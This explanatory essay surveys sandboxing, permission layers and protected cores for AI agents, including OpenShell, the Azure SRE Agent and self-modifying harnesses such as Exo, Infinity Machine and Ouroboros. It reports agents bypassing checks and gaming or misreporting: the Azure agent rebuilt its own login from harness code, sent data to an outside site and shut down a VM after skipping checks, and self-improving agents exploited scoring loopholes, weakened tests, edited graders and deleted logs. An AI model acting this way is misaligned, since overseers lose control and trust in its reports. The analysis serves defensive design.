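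A firm using OpenShell writes its policy in a text file. OpenShell fixes the rules on files and processes when it creates the sandbox, so changing them means replacing the sandbox. The rules on network access and credentials can change while the agent works. According to NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, a supervisor that can't fetch an update keeps using the last configuration that worked, which Cloudflare calls "failing stale".

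### One blocked request

Suppose the firm's coding agent wants to update some documentation on GitHub. It uses gh, GitHub's command-line program, but the policy doesn't mention GitHub. The request then goes through these steps:

1. gh tries to connect to api.github.com. Under Docker, a common program for running containers, the sandbox has no network connection of its own, so software inside it passes the attempt to the supervisor over a private channel.
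2. The supervisor looks for a rule that matches the address, the port and the program. It also compares the program's digital fingerprint with the one it recorded when it first saw that program, and refuses if they differ.
3. It finds no matching rule and refuses the connection. gh receives an error message that names the address, port and program and reports that a rule is missing.
4. The supervisor writes a log entry with the program, its process number, the destination and the reason for the refusal. The entry follows a standard format that common security monitoring products can read.

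If the policy did allow the connection, gh would still need to log in. The agent has only a placeholder instead of the real GitHub token. The supervisor decrypts the request, checks that the credential is valid for that address and path, and swaps in the real token before forwarding the request. An attacker who persuades the agent to reveal its credentials therefore gets a useless placeholder.

To do this, the supervisor has to read the agent's encrypted web traffic, which makes it the kind of middlebox that caused trouble for TLS. Some services require a program to present its own certificate, which doesn't work if the supervisor decrypts the connection. The firm can exempt these services, but then the supervisor can't inspect their traffic or insert credentials.

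Some of OpenShell's default settings are also weaker than its design suggests. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains that if a rule allows an address without naming a protocol, the agent can send any kind of web request there. If the firm adds rules about individual requests, the supervisor by default logs violations but still forwards the requests. NVIDIA recommends starting this way to find mistakes in the rules, then switching to blocking. If the firm forgets to switch, requests that break the rules, such as ones to delete files, will still go through.

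Even with blocking on, the rules for ordinary web requests check the method and the path. For example, they can let an agent read from a service but not write to it. They could let an agent reach the bank's payment page, but they wouldn't check the amount or the recipient. The firm would still need its own permission layer for that, as the team on seL4 did.

### What OpenShell depends on

The supervisor contains a network proxy and the Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose program for evaluating rules. Both belong to the trusted computing base (TCB), along with the gateway, its database, the container software and the software that prepares the sandbox. If the firm uses Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, it also has to trust the network plug-in that stops a sandbox from connecting directly to the internet. NVIDIA warns that using a plug-in that doesn't enforce this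 restriction removes an independent barrier.

The Linux kernel is the largest part of the trusted computing base. OpenShell relies on the kernel's Landlock feature to limit which files a program can open, and on seccomp to limit which system calls it can make. The seccomp rules block many calls that help attackers escape from containers or observe other programs. This leaves the agent less of the kernel to attack, but it doesn't make the kernel smaller, and a fault in any remaining call could still give an attacker control of the machine.

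Red Hat therefore goes too far in saying that a manipulated agent cannot bypass controls in the kernel. Also, the kernel only helps force web requests through the supervisor, whose proxy decides which to allow. An agent could get out through a flaw in that proxy, much as OpenAI models escaped in July 2026.

A firm can reduce its dependence on a shared kernel by running each sandbox in a virtual machine, which OpenShell supports. The agent then has its own copy of Linux and no network device, so it doesn't gain control of the host just by taking over that copy. The software that separates the virtual machines becomes part of the TCB instead.

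In May 2026, NVIDIA's supervisor ran inside each sandbox and started the agent as a restricted process. By October, NVIDIA described the supervisor as completely separate from the sandbox. This improves security, because an agent that breaks through the restrictions on its own process is no longer in the same sandbox as the program that handles the real credentials. But moving a function out of the core shrinks the trusted computing base (TCB) only if the function also loses privilege. The supervisor still handles those credentials and decides what to allow, so the TCB is no smaller.

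Some research projects call their permission layers for agents "kernels", but these layers can be large. Governed MCP, for example, has about 194,000 lines of kernel code, at least 16 times as many as seL4. AgentKernel, from September 2026, has a TCB that is large by its own description and contains language-model classifiers.

### How often OpenShell changed in 2026

*How OpenShell Works* calls the gateway, the supervisor and the command-line tool "stable" components, but OpenShell changed quickly. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* say that OpenShell is released frequently. It had reached version 0.0.85 by mid-July and 0.1.2 by 29 September. *NVIDIA OpenShell*, a page in Agent Security Index's directory of security products, dates version 0.1.7 to 3 November. If NVIDIA skipped no version numbers, it released five versions in the five weeks after 29 September.

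| Part of the core | Changes in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Interface | Version 0.1.7 stopped writing logs in older formats. NVIDIA announced a new policy language. |
| Code | The supervisor moved out of the sandbox. Version 0.1.6 made gateways refuse to start without authentication. Version 0.1.7 replaced vulnerable libraries. |
| Rules | Network and credential rules could change while an agent was working. File and process rules required a new sandbox. |

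All three parts therefore changed within a few months, and at least one of the changes broke programs that read the old log formats, so their owners had to update them. OpenShell doesn't support the claim that a core seldom changes. It is a young product, though, and several of the changes made it safer. Since May, for example, NVIDIA has moved the supervisor out of the sandbox.

A firm that uses OpenShell doesn't have to install every version. According to NVIDIA, NemoClaw, another NVIDIA product, accepts only the specific OpenShell files that its developers have reviewed. A firm could do the same and move to a new version a few times a year. Its core would then change slowly even though OpenShell changes every week, but the firm would need a faster way to install fixes such as replacements for vulnerable libraries.

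### Who may widen a policy

An agent that works for hours will probably need something its policy doesn't allow. When it requests an address outside the policy, OpenShell by default blocks the request and shows it to a human operator, who can approve the address. The approval lasts until someone destroys the sandbox, so an agent on a long task can accumulate permissions it needed only once.

The firm can also turn on the policy advisor, which lets the agent propose rules. In the GitHub example, the agent would learn from gh's error message where to send a proposal. It might ask for permission to write files with gh in one project's documentation folder. A developer outside the sandbox would approve the rule or reject it with a reason. If the rule was rejected for covering too many folders, for example, the agent could propose a narrower one. After approval, the supervisor loads the new rule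 without restarting the sandbox, and the log records the proposal, the decision and the change.

NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* recommends that developers judge the rule itself and treat the agent's explanation as supporting context. This is sensible because an agent affected by prompt injection may give a convincing explanation for a harmful rule. Developers also cannot approve some requests. For instance, OpenShell blocks the local addresses from which a cloud computer can obtain its own credentials, and no rule can override this.

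If developers have to approve dozens of requests a day, they may stop reading them. OpenShell therefore has a mode that approves some changes automatically. Red Hat describes four checks that version 0.0.85 makes first:

- whether the rule gives access to those local addresses
- whether it lets the agent reach a service for which it has credentials through a protocol that the supervisor can't inspect
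- whether it lets a program use credentials at a new destination
- whether it allows a new kind of request, such as deletion, where the program already uses credentials

If all four answers are no and OpenShell has raised no other security note, the rule takes effect and is logged as automatic.

These checks protect credentials much better than they protect data. If an agent asked to send files to a public website where it has no account, none of the four checks would flag the rule, since it involves no credentials and no local address. Yet NVIDIA warns that every allowed address is a possible route for leaking data. Unless a security note blocked the rule, the agent could gain permission to send the firm's contracts to an outsider without anyone reading the request.

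### Proving that a policy stays within a limit

The policy prover offers a more general check, because it compares a policy with a limit that the organisation chooses. We can describe each action by a program, an address, a port, a method and a path. Let *M* be the set of actions the organisation is willing to allow at most, and *P* the set that a proposed policy allows. The policy is acceptable if *P* ⊆ *M*. To check this, a solver searches for an action *x* such that

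*x* ∈ *P* and *x* ∉ *M*.

A solver can check whether a proposed policy stays within the firm's limit. It either proves that the policy allows nothing the limit forbids or finds an example of a forbidden action that the policy would allow. Suppose the limit lets gh read the whole project but write only to the documentation folder, and the agent proposes a rule that lets gh write anywhere in the project. The solver might return a request to overwrite the payment program. A reviewer would immediately see what was wrong with the rule, whereas testing a few hundred typical requests might have missed the problem.

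Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, introduces the method using Z3, the solver that Progent also uses, and cites earlier AWS work on proofs about access policies for its cloud services. NVIDIA's switch to the Cedar policy language should make such comparisons more dependable. One reason for the switch, according to Raman (2026) in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, is that comparing two Cedar policies is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether one allows more than the other. Another is that Cedar could later support temporal policies, which depend on the timing or order of events. Such a policy might catch the agents that split one transfer into many small payments, if the supervisor could see the amounts.

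OpenShell's test is looser than Progent's. Progent automatically accepts a revision only if it allows nothing new, but a firm that accepted every OpenShell policy within its limit would let the agent gain permissions up to that limit. This suits long tasks with unpredictable needs. It also makes the choice of limit very important, because one that covers everything any agent might ever need would provide little protection.

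The proof covers only what the solver's model of the policy includes. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the prover checks "modeled permissions", including access that comes with a connected service. The proof doesn't establish that the supervisor enforces the policy correctly, and the firm still has to turn on blocking. It also doesn't show that an allowed action is harmless. If the limit lets an agent read a private project and write to a public one, the agent can copy secrets into the public one without exceeding the limit.

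### What went wrong with the Azure SRE Agent

NVIDIA has published more about OpenShell's design than about its failures. In August 2026, by contrast, Microsoft engineers described four incidents that had led them to redesign the Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. The agent had been in production for a year, and none of the incidents involved an attacker.

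| What the agent did | Microsoft's response |
|---|---|
| When its GitHub login expired, it read the source code of its own harness, rebuilt the login procedure, had a researcher complete the login and saved the new credentials. | Moved the agent's code and tools to a separate virtual machine, away from the harness |
| It couldn't read a screenshot, so it sent the test image to a free text-recognition website. | Blocked outgoing connections unless a rule allows them |
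| It found a customer's secret in some code, quoted it in a report and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. | Is testing a filter that removes secrets before the model sees them |
| It was supposed to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third, but it shut the machine down anyway because a similar case had been safe before. | Requires human approval for every change, while it develops a way to assess risk |

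The first incident happened because the harness, the tools, the credentials and code written by the model were all on one machine. The agent could also have read, changed or stopped any further checks Microsoft added to the harness. Under the new design, each agent has its own virtual machine with its own kernel. Microsoft chose virtual machines over containers because containers share their host's kernel.

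Like OpenShell, the Azure system gives the agent placeholders for credentials, but with tighter limits. Each placeholder works for one operation at one destination during a single tool call, then expires. A placeholder for sending changes to one GitHub project can't be used for another. The restriction to one project matters because the sites an agent needs to reach are often where a thief would send stolen data.

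The rules about who can give the agent more permissions are also stricter. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* explains that only a user with the administrator role can grant it temporary permissions, and that the action fails if the administrator lacks the necessary rights. This prevents anyone from using the agent to do something they couldn't do themselves. By contrast, a permission granted through OpenShell's operator approval lasts as long as the sandbox does.

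Even so, the agent shut down the virtual machine through a route that the approval rules didn't cover. Microsoft also reports that it recently closed a gap that let an agent use one tool to take an action blocked in another. Another gap let an outside tool server that used the Model Context Protocol quietly extend what its tools did after Microsoft had approved them, and the protocol offered no way to detect this. Rules attached to individual tools are easy to get around by accident, because an agent that can't use one tool will look for another. Rules about credentials and network connections are more reliable, because every tool needs credentials and a connection to affect anything outside the virtual machine.

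The product's default settings didn't always match the design. Microsoft's June 2026 guide, *Network integration*, listed unrestricted network access as the default, though Microsoft recommended it only for short-lived test environments without sensitive data. Two months later, the engineers described a system that blocks outgoing connections by default. A customer who had accepted the June defaults would have had no protection against another incident like the one with the screenshot.

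### Language models inside the core

Under Microsoft's current rule, the agent can read without asking, needs approval for every change and can't delete anything. But Microsoft's engineers point out that if people have to approve every step, they are still doing the work "one click at a time". The engineers are therefore building a guard, separate from the agent, that scores each action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is. Low-risk actions go ahead and the rest wait for a person's approval. The engineers call this the least settled part of their design.

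An ordinary program without a language model could have prevented the shutdown by requiring five successful checks from the past ten minutes and refusing when it found only three. But it is much harder to write a fixed rule that determines whether a log really shows that a server has failed. A language model may judge this better, so designers will be tempted to use one.

NVIDIA's researchers published a prototype in August 2026 in which an AI reviewer approves policy changes for agents on long tasks. If the reviewer can approve a change without a person, it belongs to the trusted computing base. An attacker can try to persuade it, as with the second model in KAIROS. Showing the reviewer only the proposed rule, without the agent's explanation, would remove the easiest way to influence it. But the rule would still contain web addresses and file paths, and an attacker who chooses those names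 can hide an instruction in them.

The firm can limit the damage by giving the model only the power to refuse. It would first use the policy prover to reject any rule that exceeds the limit, then let the model reject others. Even if the model were fooled, it could not grant more than the firm had decided to risk. But without a person to approve the rules that remain, the firm would depend on the model to catch every harmful change within the limit.

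A language model in the core also affects how often the core has to change. If the firm replaces the reviewer whenever a better model appears, its engineers have to test the core again each time, because the new model may make different mistakes. The firm can instead keep the reviewer it has tested, but then a model from 2026 may have to judge proposals from the much more capable agents of 2028.

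## Agents that rewrite themselves around a protected core

OpenShell lets an agent propose new permissions, but people still write the harness around it. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent rewrite most of its own harness while it works, without changing the model. A protected layer keeps the agent's history and determines when a new version of the harness takes effect.

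Developers who automate harness design usually have a separate program try variations of the harness on test tasks. Such tasks are often missing. For example, Krentsel and colleagues cite a study in which 75% of the teams interviewed evaluated their agents without a benchmark. Krentsel and colleagues dropped the separate program because a harness is code stored in files, which the agent already has tools to edit.

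Suppose the firm's invoice agent notices that it spends most of its budget rereading the full list of orders. On Exo, it could fix this in the middle of its work:

1. The agent opens its own source code, which Exo places in its sandbox alongside its other files.
2. It writes a tool that looks up one order by number, and changes the code that builds the model's input so that the full list no longer appears there.
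3. It asks a protected program, the guardian, to activate the new version.
4. The guardian builds the new version and checks it. If the check succeeds, the new version replaces the old one, and the agent continues with the same invoice.

This arrangement has two obvious dangers. A faulty edit can disable both the agent and the code it would need to repair itself. An edit can also erase the agent's records, including those of what has already failed.

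### What Exo protects

Exo's protected layer contains the agent's history, a store that keeps old versions of its memory and other files, the credentials, the interface to the sandbox, and the guardian. The agent can rewrite everything else, including its tools, its prompts, the code that selects what the model sees, and its strategy for improving itself. Krentsel and colleagues call this editable program the executor.

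The idea for this division came from the exokernel, an operating system design from 1995. Engler, Kaashoek and O'Toole, in *Exokernel*, objected that traditional operating systems fix the form of services such as virtual memory, which limits what applications can do. Their kernel exposes the hardware through a low-level interface, and each application can bring its own "library operating system", which nobody else has to trust. Engler (1998), in *The Exokernel Operating System Architecture*, described this as separating management from protection. For example, the kernel can ensure that a program uses only its own part of the disk, while the program decides how to arrange its files there. Similarly, Exo's core keeps the whole history, and the executor decides which parts to show the model.

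A low-level interface also contains fewer decisions that someone may later regret, so it should change less, but Krentsel and colleagues did not test this.

They state the protection as two rules. At step *t*, the system's state is *s*ₜ = (*d*ₜ, *e*ₜ, *π*ₜ), where *d*ₜ is the stored data, *e*ₜ is the sandbox and *π*ₜ is the active executor. If *H*(*d*) is the history contained in the data, the first rule is

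*H*(*d*ₜ) ⪯ *H*(*d*ₜ₊₁).

The symbol ⪯ means that the new history begins with the entire old history, unchanged. The agent can therefore add to its history but cannot rewrite or delete any of it.

The second rule concerns a proposed executor *π′*. The guardian *G* returns either 1 or 0, and

*π*ₜ₊₁ = *π′* if *G*(*s*ₜ, *π′*) = 1, and *π*ₜ₊₁ = *π*ₜ otherwise.

A proof by induction shows that the first rule survives any number of edits. The rule holds at the start, and it holds after each step if every operation on protected data goes through the core and preserves the rule. By the same reasoning, if the guardian accepts only executors with a certain property, every executor has that property when it becomes active.

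The proof requires mediation, which Exo doesn't always provide. Krentsel and colleagues warn that their development configuration leaves the storage broadly writable and does not enforce the restrictions. The rules also don't guarantee that the agent keeps working. An executor that hangs can't request its own replacement, so something else must be able to stop it and start an older version.

### Savings on repetitive work

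Krentsel and colleagues compared Exo on several benchmarks with a version of its starting harness that could not edit itself. In AppWorld, the agent handles everyday requests such as working out payments to roommates. In SREGym, it diagnoses faults in running services, and in Continual Learning Bench, it fixes a series of software bugs.

| Test | Measure | Fixed harness | Exo |
|---|---|---:|---:|
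| AppWorld | Tasks passed | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| | Model cost per task | $0.359 | $0.141 |
| | Total cost, including learning | $57.36 | $32.70 |
| SREGym | Median diagnosis time | 81 s | 53 s |
| | Model cost per incident | $0.892 | $0.584 |
| Continual Learning Bench | Model cost per issue | $0.507 | $0.436 |

On AppWorld, the agent learned from 50 tasks with feedback and then did 100 others without feedback. The cost of the later tasks fell by 61%, with no change in the pass rate. In one of the three runs, the savings had covered the cost of learning by the ninth task. On SREGym, diagnosis time fell by 35%, and the agent usually began with a tool it had written to collect unhealthy components and suspicious log entries in one step.

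These tests suit an agent that builds tools, because the later AppWorld tasks were variants of the 50 it had practised on, and the SREGym incidents came from the same families of faults, though on different applications.

When the work was less repetitive, Exo did worse than harnesses that people had written. In a game based on RuneScape, the agents had to complete as many quests as possible, and each quest needed different items and steps. Exo's model cost per quest point was $0.28, against $0.24 for OpenAI's Codex and $0.21 for Pi, another coding agent. Training combat skills, which is very repetitive, cost $3.71 on Exo, $7.26 on Codex and $7.95 on Pi, though each figure comes from a single run. Exo was still more expensive for the first 25 minutes of combat training, while the agent was building its tools.

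The agent gained little on AppWorld when it used a weak model, gpt-5-mini. It made few edits and never reused its new tools on the later tasks. It passed 59% of tasks at a cost of $6.63, while the fixed harness passed 55% at $6.73.

The savings are good evidence for letting the periphery change. They are weaker evidence for protecting the core, because Krentsel and colleagues did not test a self-editing agent without the protections. We therefore don't know how often the protected history or the guardian rescued a run.

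### Twenty thousand lines around one thousand

Exo's core runtime, which includes the protected mechanisms, has about 20,000 lines of code. The starting policy, which the agent can change, has about 1,000. The core runtime is nearly twice as large as seL4 and, unlike seL4, has no proof of correctness. Checking the protected layer thoroughly would mean reading a lot of code, although Krentsel and colleagues describe it as minimal, and it may be minimal in what it does. The trusted computing base also includes the sandbox software and the operating system underneath.

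The default guardian checks only that the new version builds. Suppose the invoice agent's new tool drops the last digit of each order number. The program would still build, so the guardian would activate it, and the agent would start comparing invoices with the wrong orders. The guardian would also accept an edit that removed the comparison. Because the default guardian mainly protects the agent from edits that leave it unable to start, the firm would still need its own permission layer to protect its money.

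Krentsel and colleagues suggest stricter guardians, which could test a new version in a copy of the environment, have a language model inspect it, or ask a person. They leave these for future work, but other researchers have measured what stricter checks catch.

### Gates that test behaviour

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, studied agents that write new rules for themselves after a failure. Their gate replays up to three sessions that failed in the same way and up to two protected sessions, in which some scores were good. Let Δⱼ(*i*) be the change in score *j* on session *i*, and let *k* be the score that the new rule is meant to improve. The gate keeps the rule if

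Δₖ(*i*) ≥ 0.05 for at least one failed session *i*, and
Δⱼ(*i*) > −0.05 for every replayed session *i* and every score *j*.

Across 16 runs the agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate kept 1,244. Replay caused 383 of the rejections. In 211 of those (55%), the rule had fixed the original failure but made something else worse. A gate that tested only whether the fix worked would have accepted all 211. Since the gate replayed at most two protected sessions, it probably missed other damage.

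The gate's effectiveness depends heavily on whether replay is possible. Replay wasn't possible on a set of command-line tasks, so the gate only checked whether the failure recurred in the next three sessions. It rejected none of the rules proposed for those tasks.

Rules that each pass a check individually can still do harm together. In one run, the agent scored 0.017 higher than an unmodified agent, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the first quarter of the tasks, when it had about 13 rules. By the last quarter it had about 70 rules and scored 0.016 lower. Tayebati and colleagues also replayed old sessions with all the rules active, but this second check tested for large drops in single sessions and missed a small decline spread over many.

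The gated agents scored higher than unmodified ones in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. The gated agents cost 1.72 times as much in total and took 1.7 to 7 times as long. Tayebati and colleagues did not test agents that kept every rule they wrote, so the benefit of the gate itself is unmeasured. They also assumed that the agent was not trying to get around the gate.

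A second experiment, in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), did compare gated and ungated changes. It started from a 142-line harness that solved 2 of 40 unseen bug-fixing tasks. In one condition, a coding model rewrote the whole harness at once. In the other, it changed one module at a time, and a gate checked each change on separate validation tasks.

| | Original harness | Ungated rewrite | Gated changes |
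|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tasks solved, out of 40 | 2 | 17 | 16 |
| Tokens per task | 114,800 | 451,600 | 46,700 |
| Tasks solved with another, stronger model | 4 | 12 | 15 |

The gated harness solved about as many tasks as the ungated one with roughly a tenth of the tokens. One reason is that the ungated rewrite raised the limit on the agent's turns from 12 to 28. The gate had rejected a similar change, from 12 to 18, because it improved results on the development tasks but hurt them on the validation tasks and exceeded a token limit. With only 40 tasks, the differences in the number solved are too small to rank the two methods, but the difference in token use is large. The gated search was longer, with 100 trial runs instead of 24.

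Shah and Kathrotia also tried changing only the written instructions, first by adding a rule that the agent must never finish without a tested fix. With this rule, the agent solved one of 40 tasks, and on half of the tasks the share of runs that ended without a proper check rose from 15% to 30%. When they put the same requirement into the harness's code, that share fell to zero.

Their general rule is that an editable harness must never control its own permissions, its grader or its logs. They cite audits in which self-improving agents weakened tests, edited scoring scripts and deleted records of their own actions when they had access to those files. Even a well-protected gate tests only some of the situations an agent will meet, and its approvals can go out of date.

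### Undoing a change

If a bad edit gets past the gate, the firm has to be able to undo it. Exo can restore the executor, the stored data and the sandbox independently. If the invoice agent's new tool is faulty but the work so far is sound, the firm can restore the old executor and keep the files. It can also keep the tool and restore only the files, for example when a good tool was used on the wrong folder. In both cases the history records the failed attempt, so the agent can avoid repeating it.

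A snapshot of a Docker sandbox does not include the memory of running programs, and restoring a snapshot of any kind cannot unsend an email or reverse a payment.

Rollback can also create a security problem. Suppose the firm lets the agent spend 5,000 euros a day. The agent spends 4,000 in the morning, and then someone restores an earlier version. If the spending record is rolled back too, the agent can spend another 5,000 that day. Copying the agent can also multiply its allowance, as copying the permission layer could. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, treat a restored agent as a new generation that does not regain what its predecessors used. Limits apply to all versions and copies combined, and no version can certify itself. They prove that these rules hold if every protected action passes a check and the records are complete and durable.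 The firm therefore has to keep the spending record in the core, outside anything a rollback restores.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Earlier self-improving systems had fixed parts. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) considered such proofs impossible in practice and used tests instead. In each of 80 rounds, their system picks a coding agent from an archive, has it edit its own code, and scores the result on a benchmark. The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

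The agents could not change the archive or the method of choosing from it. A new agent entered the archive if it compiled and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent. Two ancestors of the best agent had scored worse than their parents, so a gate that rejected every decline would have discarded them. A firm could keep lower-scoring versions in an archive for experiments and apply the strict gate only to the version that handles its invoices.

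Zhang and colleagues also suggested making part of a self-improving system unmodifiable, so that it could evaluate and halt the rest. In a separate experiment, they rewarded agents for no longer making up results from tools they hadn't used. The agents more often raised their score without solving the problem when they could see the code that checked for made-up results. The checking code therefore has to be hidden from the agents as well as protected from changes.

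### The Infinity Machine's kernel and genome

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that combines a fixed kernel, hidden tests and a strict gate. The agent works on problems whose answers a program can check. It can propose changes to what the paper calls the genome, but it cannot write to the kernel.

| Kernel | Genome |
|---|---|
| Scoring programs and hidden test data | Prompts |
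| Archive of earlier versions | Tools and their tests |
| The gate | Skills and a playbook of lessons |
| Budget and policy | The procedure for proposing changes |

Anything that would let the agent change its own grade belongs in the kernel. The gate accepts a change to the genome only under these conditions:

- The change affects at most 12 files, all of them in the genome.
- The score doesn't fall by more than 0.03 on either of two sets of test tasks.
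- The cost is at most 1.5 times that of the current version.
- The score doesn't rise by more than 0.3. A larger gain waits for a person to review it, presumably because it may mean that something is wrong with the test.

The margin of 0.03 allows for random variation, but if the gate compares each version only with the one before, ten changes that each lose 0.02 could all pass and together lose 0.2.

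Ganesan applied the system to fourteen problems over six days in October 2026 and spent about $180 on the models. The system improved on the published results for four open problems in quantum information. For example, it found a circuit that prepares a particular error-corrected state in six layers of gates, while the best earlier circuit with the same number of gates needed eight.

The original genome produced all of these results, without any self-improvement. Only one change that the system wrote for itself reached the gate. It added four lessons to the playbook, such as not repeating a search already recorded in earlier notes. The score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on one set of tasks and stayed at 1.000 on the other, but the gate rejected the change because the cost was 2.02 times as high. The gate worked as Ganesan designed it to, but one rejected change is very little evidence of how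 well it separates good changes from bad ones.

### Scoring programs that agents exploited

The kernel kept agents from editing the scoring programs, but agents still exploited mistakes in those programs four times. In one task, they had to build the smallest neural network that adds two ten-digit numbers. The scoring program measured size by counting parameters, the network's adjustable numbers. An agent wrote four of its network's five parameters into its own code as constants, so the program counted only one. In another task, agents searched measurements of starlight for signs of planets. One agent noticed that the scoring program gave extra credit for dips in brightness seen only once or twice, and submitted 279 of them.

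In two of the four cases, the agents had described the loophole in their own reports before Ganesan found it in the scores. Reading those reports is an easy safeguard, but it depends on agents continuing to be open about what they do.

The checks on new scoring programs also had a gap. In a later mode of the system, agents choose a problem and write the scoring program themselves. The kernel tests that program on known cases, a second agent tries to fool it, and a third checks the final result without seeing it. In one run, the problem was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible. The agent wrote the range of scores backwards, so better solutions got lower scores. The existing record of 180 comparisons scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. None of the checks caught the error. It did no harm because no agent found a better solution, but the system would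 have failed to report one. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand in a chip design task.

Ganesan repaired and extended the kernel repeatedly during the project:

- Two kernel programs had skipped the records of the first 16 runs, so the system learned nothing from them until Ganesan fixed the fault.
- The scoring program for the planet search needed four rewrites.
- After a single run cost $7.15, Ganesan added a spending limit for each run.
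- Ganesan also replaced the search strategies for mathematics and machine learning by hand. The next mathematics session produced one of the four quantum results.

Ganesan calls the kernel immutable, but it was immutable only to the agents. Anderson's reference monitor was tamper-proof in the same limited sense. If the kernel had been frozen on the first day, the loopholes would have stayed open and the system would have kept learning nothing from its early runs. So a core needs an owner who can repair it quickly, at least while it is new.

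### Ouroboros, where the core also evolves

Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), in *Ouroboros*, put far less out of the agent's reach. Their agent can rewrite the central code of its harness, including the logic that reviews its changes. A separate launcher starts and supervises the agent, and a spending limit also lies outside its control. Each change to the code passes through these steps:

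1. An ordinary program runs some fixed checks and takes a digital fingerprint of the proposed change.
2. A panel of language models reviews the change against a written constitution, which is always part of the agent's context.
3. The program takes the fingerprint again and stops if anything has changed during the review.
4. The approved version becomes the harness for later tasks.

The owner chooses how much the agent may edit. In the strictest mode, the agent cannot change its own code. In the middle mode, it can change its code except for the files that govern it. In the most permissive mode, it can edit those files too if the reviewers agree. The agent cannot delete or demote the constitution's first five principles, one of which is that the operator can always shut down, restore or replace it.

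Protecting the text of a principle doesn't make a model follow it. The emergency stop is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model. When the operator sends the command /panic, the supervisor reads it before the agent does and ends all the agent's processes.

The longest documented deployment is an agent called Hope, which has talked with about 3,600 people since February 2026. By 6 August it had run for 161 days and made 1,085 changes to its own code, at a model cost of $110,600. When people pointed out that Hope sometimes sent the same message twice, it traced the fault and added a check for duplicates. Its self-review tasks were also failing because they tried to load too much code at once, so it rewrote the program that selects the files they read. The repair was sensible, but it also shows that the agent can influence what a reviewer sees.

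The review panel blocked 63.5% of Hope's recent attempts to change itself, but nobody has reported how many of the blocked changes were harmful or how many harmful ones got through. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that language models on the panel may share the agent's blind spots.

They report no case in which the agent resisted a shutdown. Once, when nearly all of its unsaved work had been deleted, a rescue mechanism added by an earlier change started automatically before the operator could reset the system. They reported no harm from this, but they take it as a reason to keep the power to halt the agent outside anything it can rewrite.

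They also treat the choice of model as a security matter. An agent that can switch to another provider may become more capable, or less likely to refuse harmful requests, without any visible change to its tools. In the firm's case, the core's rules should therefore include the list of permitted models.

Ouroboros scored 86.97% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult command-line tasks, and Razzhigaev and colleagues call this the best result reported there. But they tested a frozen version with self-modification switched off, and they didn't compare it with a version that had never modified itself. The score shows that the harness is good, but it doesn't show how much the agent's own changes contributed. Hope had no comparison agent either.

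### How long the protected parts stayed the same

Exo and the Darwin Gödel Machine provide the clearest evidence that an agent can improve its periphery without being able to change a protected core. Neither system tested its core for long. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks, with the same model and the same kind of task throughout. Exo's longest reported game runs took about nine hours of active play. It has also handled roughly ten thousand tasks in production, but Krentsel and colleagues don't report how often they changed the core during that time. The Infinity Machine's kernel needed repairs within days. Hope ran for more than five months, but its architecture was designed to let most of the core change.

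A proper test would keep one protected layer in use for several years while the models, tools and tasks around it changed, and record each time someone had to change its interface, code or rules. Exo is a reasonable candidate because its interface leaves many decisions to the executor. Its default guardian would probably change first, since checking that the code builds is not enough for an agent that handles payments.

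## The case for a safety layer that changes quickly

The Infinity Machine's kernel was new, so its repairs might become rarer with time. Some designers expect the opposite, and make safety the part of the system that changes most. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) describes one such design. The component that proposes actions, often a large AI model, stays unchanged. A separate safety component scores each proposal through a fixed interface, and maintainers patch this component whenever they find a new kind of failure.

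Supporters of a safety layer that changes quickly argue mainly that it makes mistakes easier to correct. If a model has learned in training what counts as acceptable, correcting one narrow mistake may mean retraining or withdrawing the whole model. A patch to a separate component can be small enough for someone to read.

### One patch, from discovery to release

Malomgré and Simoens use the example of a hospital whose AI assistant drafts replies to patients. For each draft, the safety component returns a safety score, a measure of how uncertain that score is, and a measure of how little auditing similar cases have had. A separate program then applies a short policy. If either measure is too high, it holds the draft for review. Otherwise, it blocks the draft if the score is unsafe and sends it if not. The auditing measure is useful because a scoring program can report low uncertainty on cases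 that nobody has checked.

A patch goes through these steps:

1. A red team, which can consist of people or programs, looks for failures. It invents a patient who asks about stopping warfarin, a blood thinner. The draft reply says that the patient could stop taking it and switch to another drug, although the medical evidence conflicts.
2. A verifier compares the draft with the hospital's written norms. One norm forbids phrases such as "stop taking" unless the evidence supports the advice, so the verifier records a violation.
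3. A triage program ranks the violation among the others that are waiting.
4. A refinement program writes a batch of three corrections. The first blocks any draft containing "stop taking". The second requires a clinician to review medication advice based on weak evidence. The third marks this kind of case as audited.
5. If the batch passes regression tests, which check that earlier behaviour still works, and has a valid signature, a release manager installs it on a few systems, then on more, then on all of them.
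6. If the results get worse, the release manager tells the systems to return to the previous version.

After the patch, the safety component blocked the draft "You should stop taking warfarin immediately", which it had previously held for review. But the patch is cruder than the norm behind it because it blocks the phrase regardless of the evidence. It would also block a reply that said "Do not stop taking warfarin".

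Malomgré and Simoens tested the loop on 15 invented cases:

| | Sent | Blocked | Held for review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before any patch | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| After the first batch | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| After the second batch | 9 | 6 | 0 |

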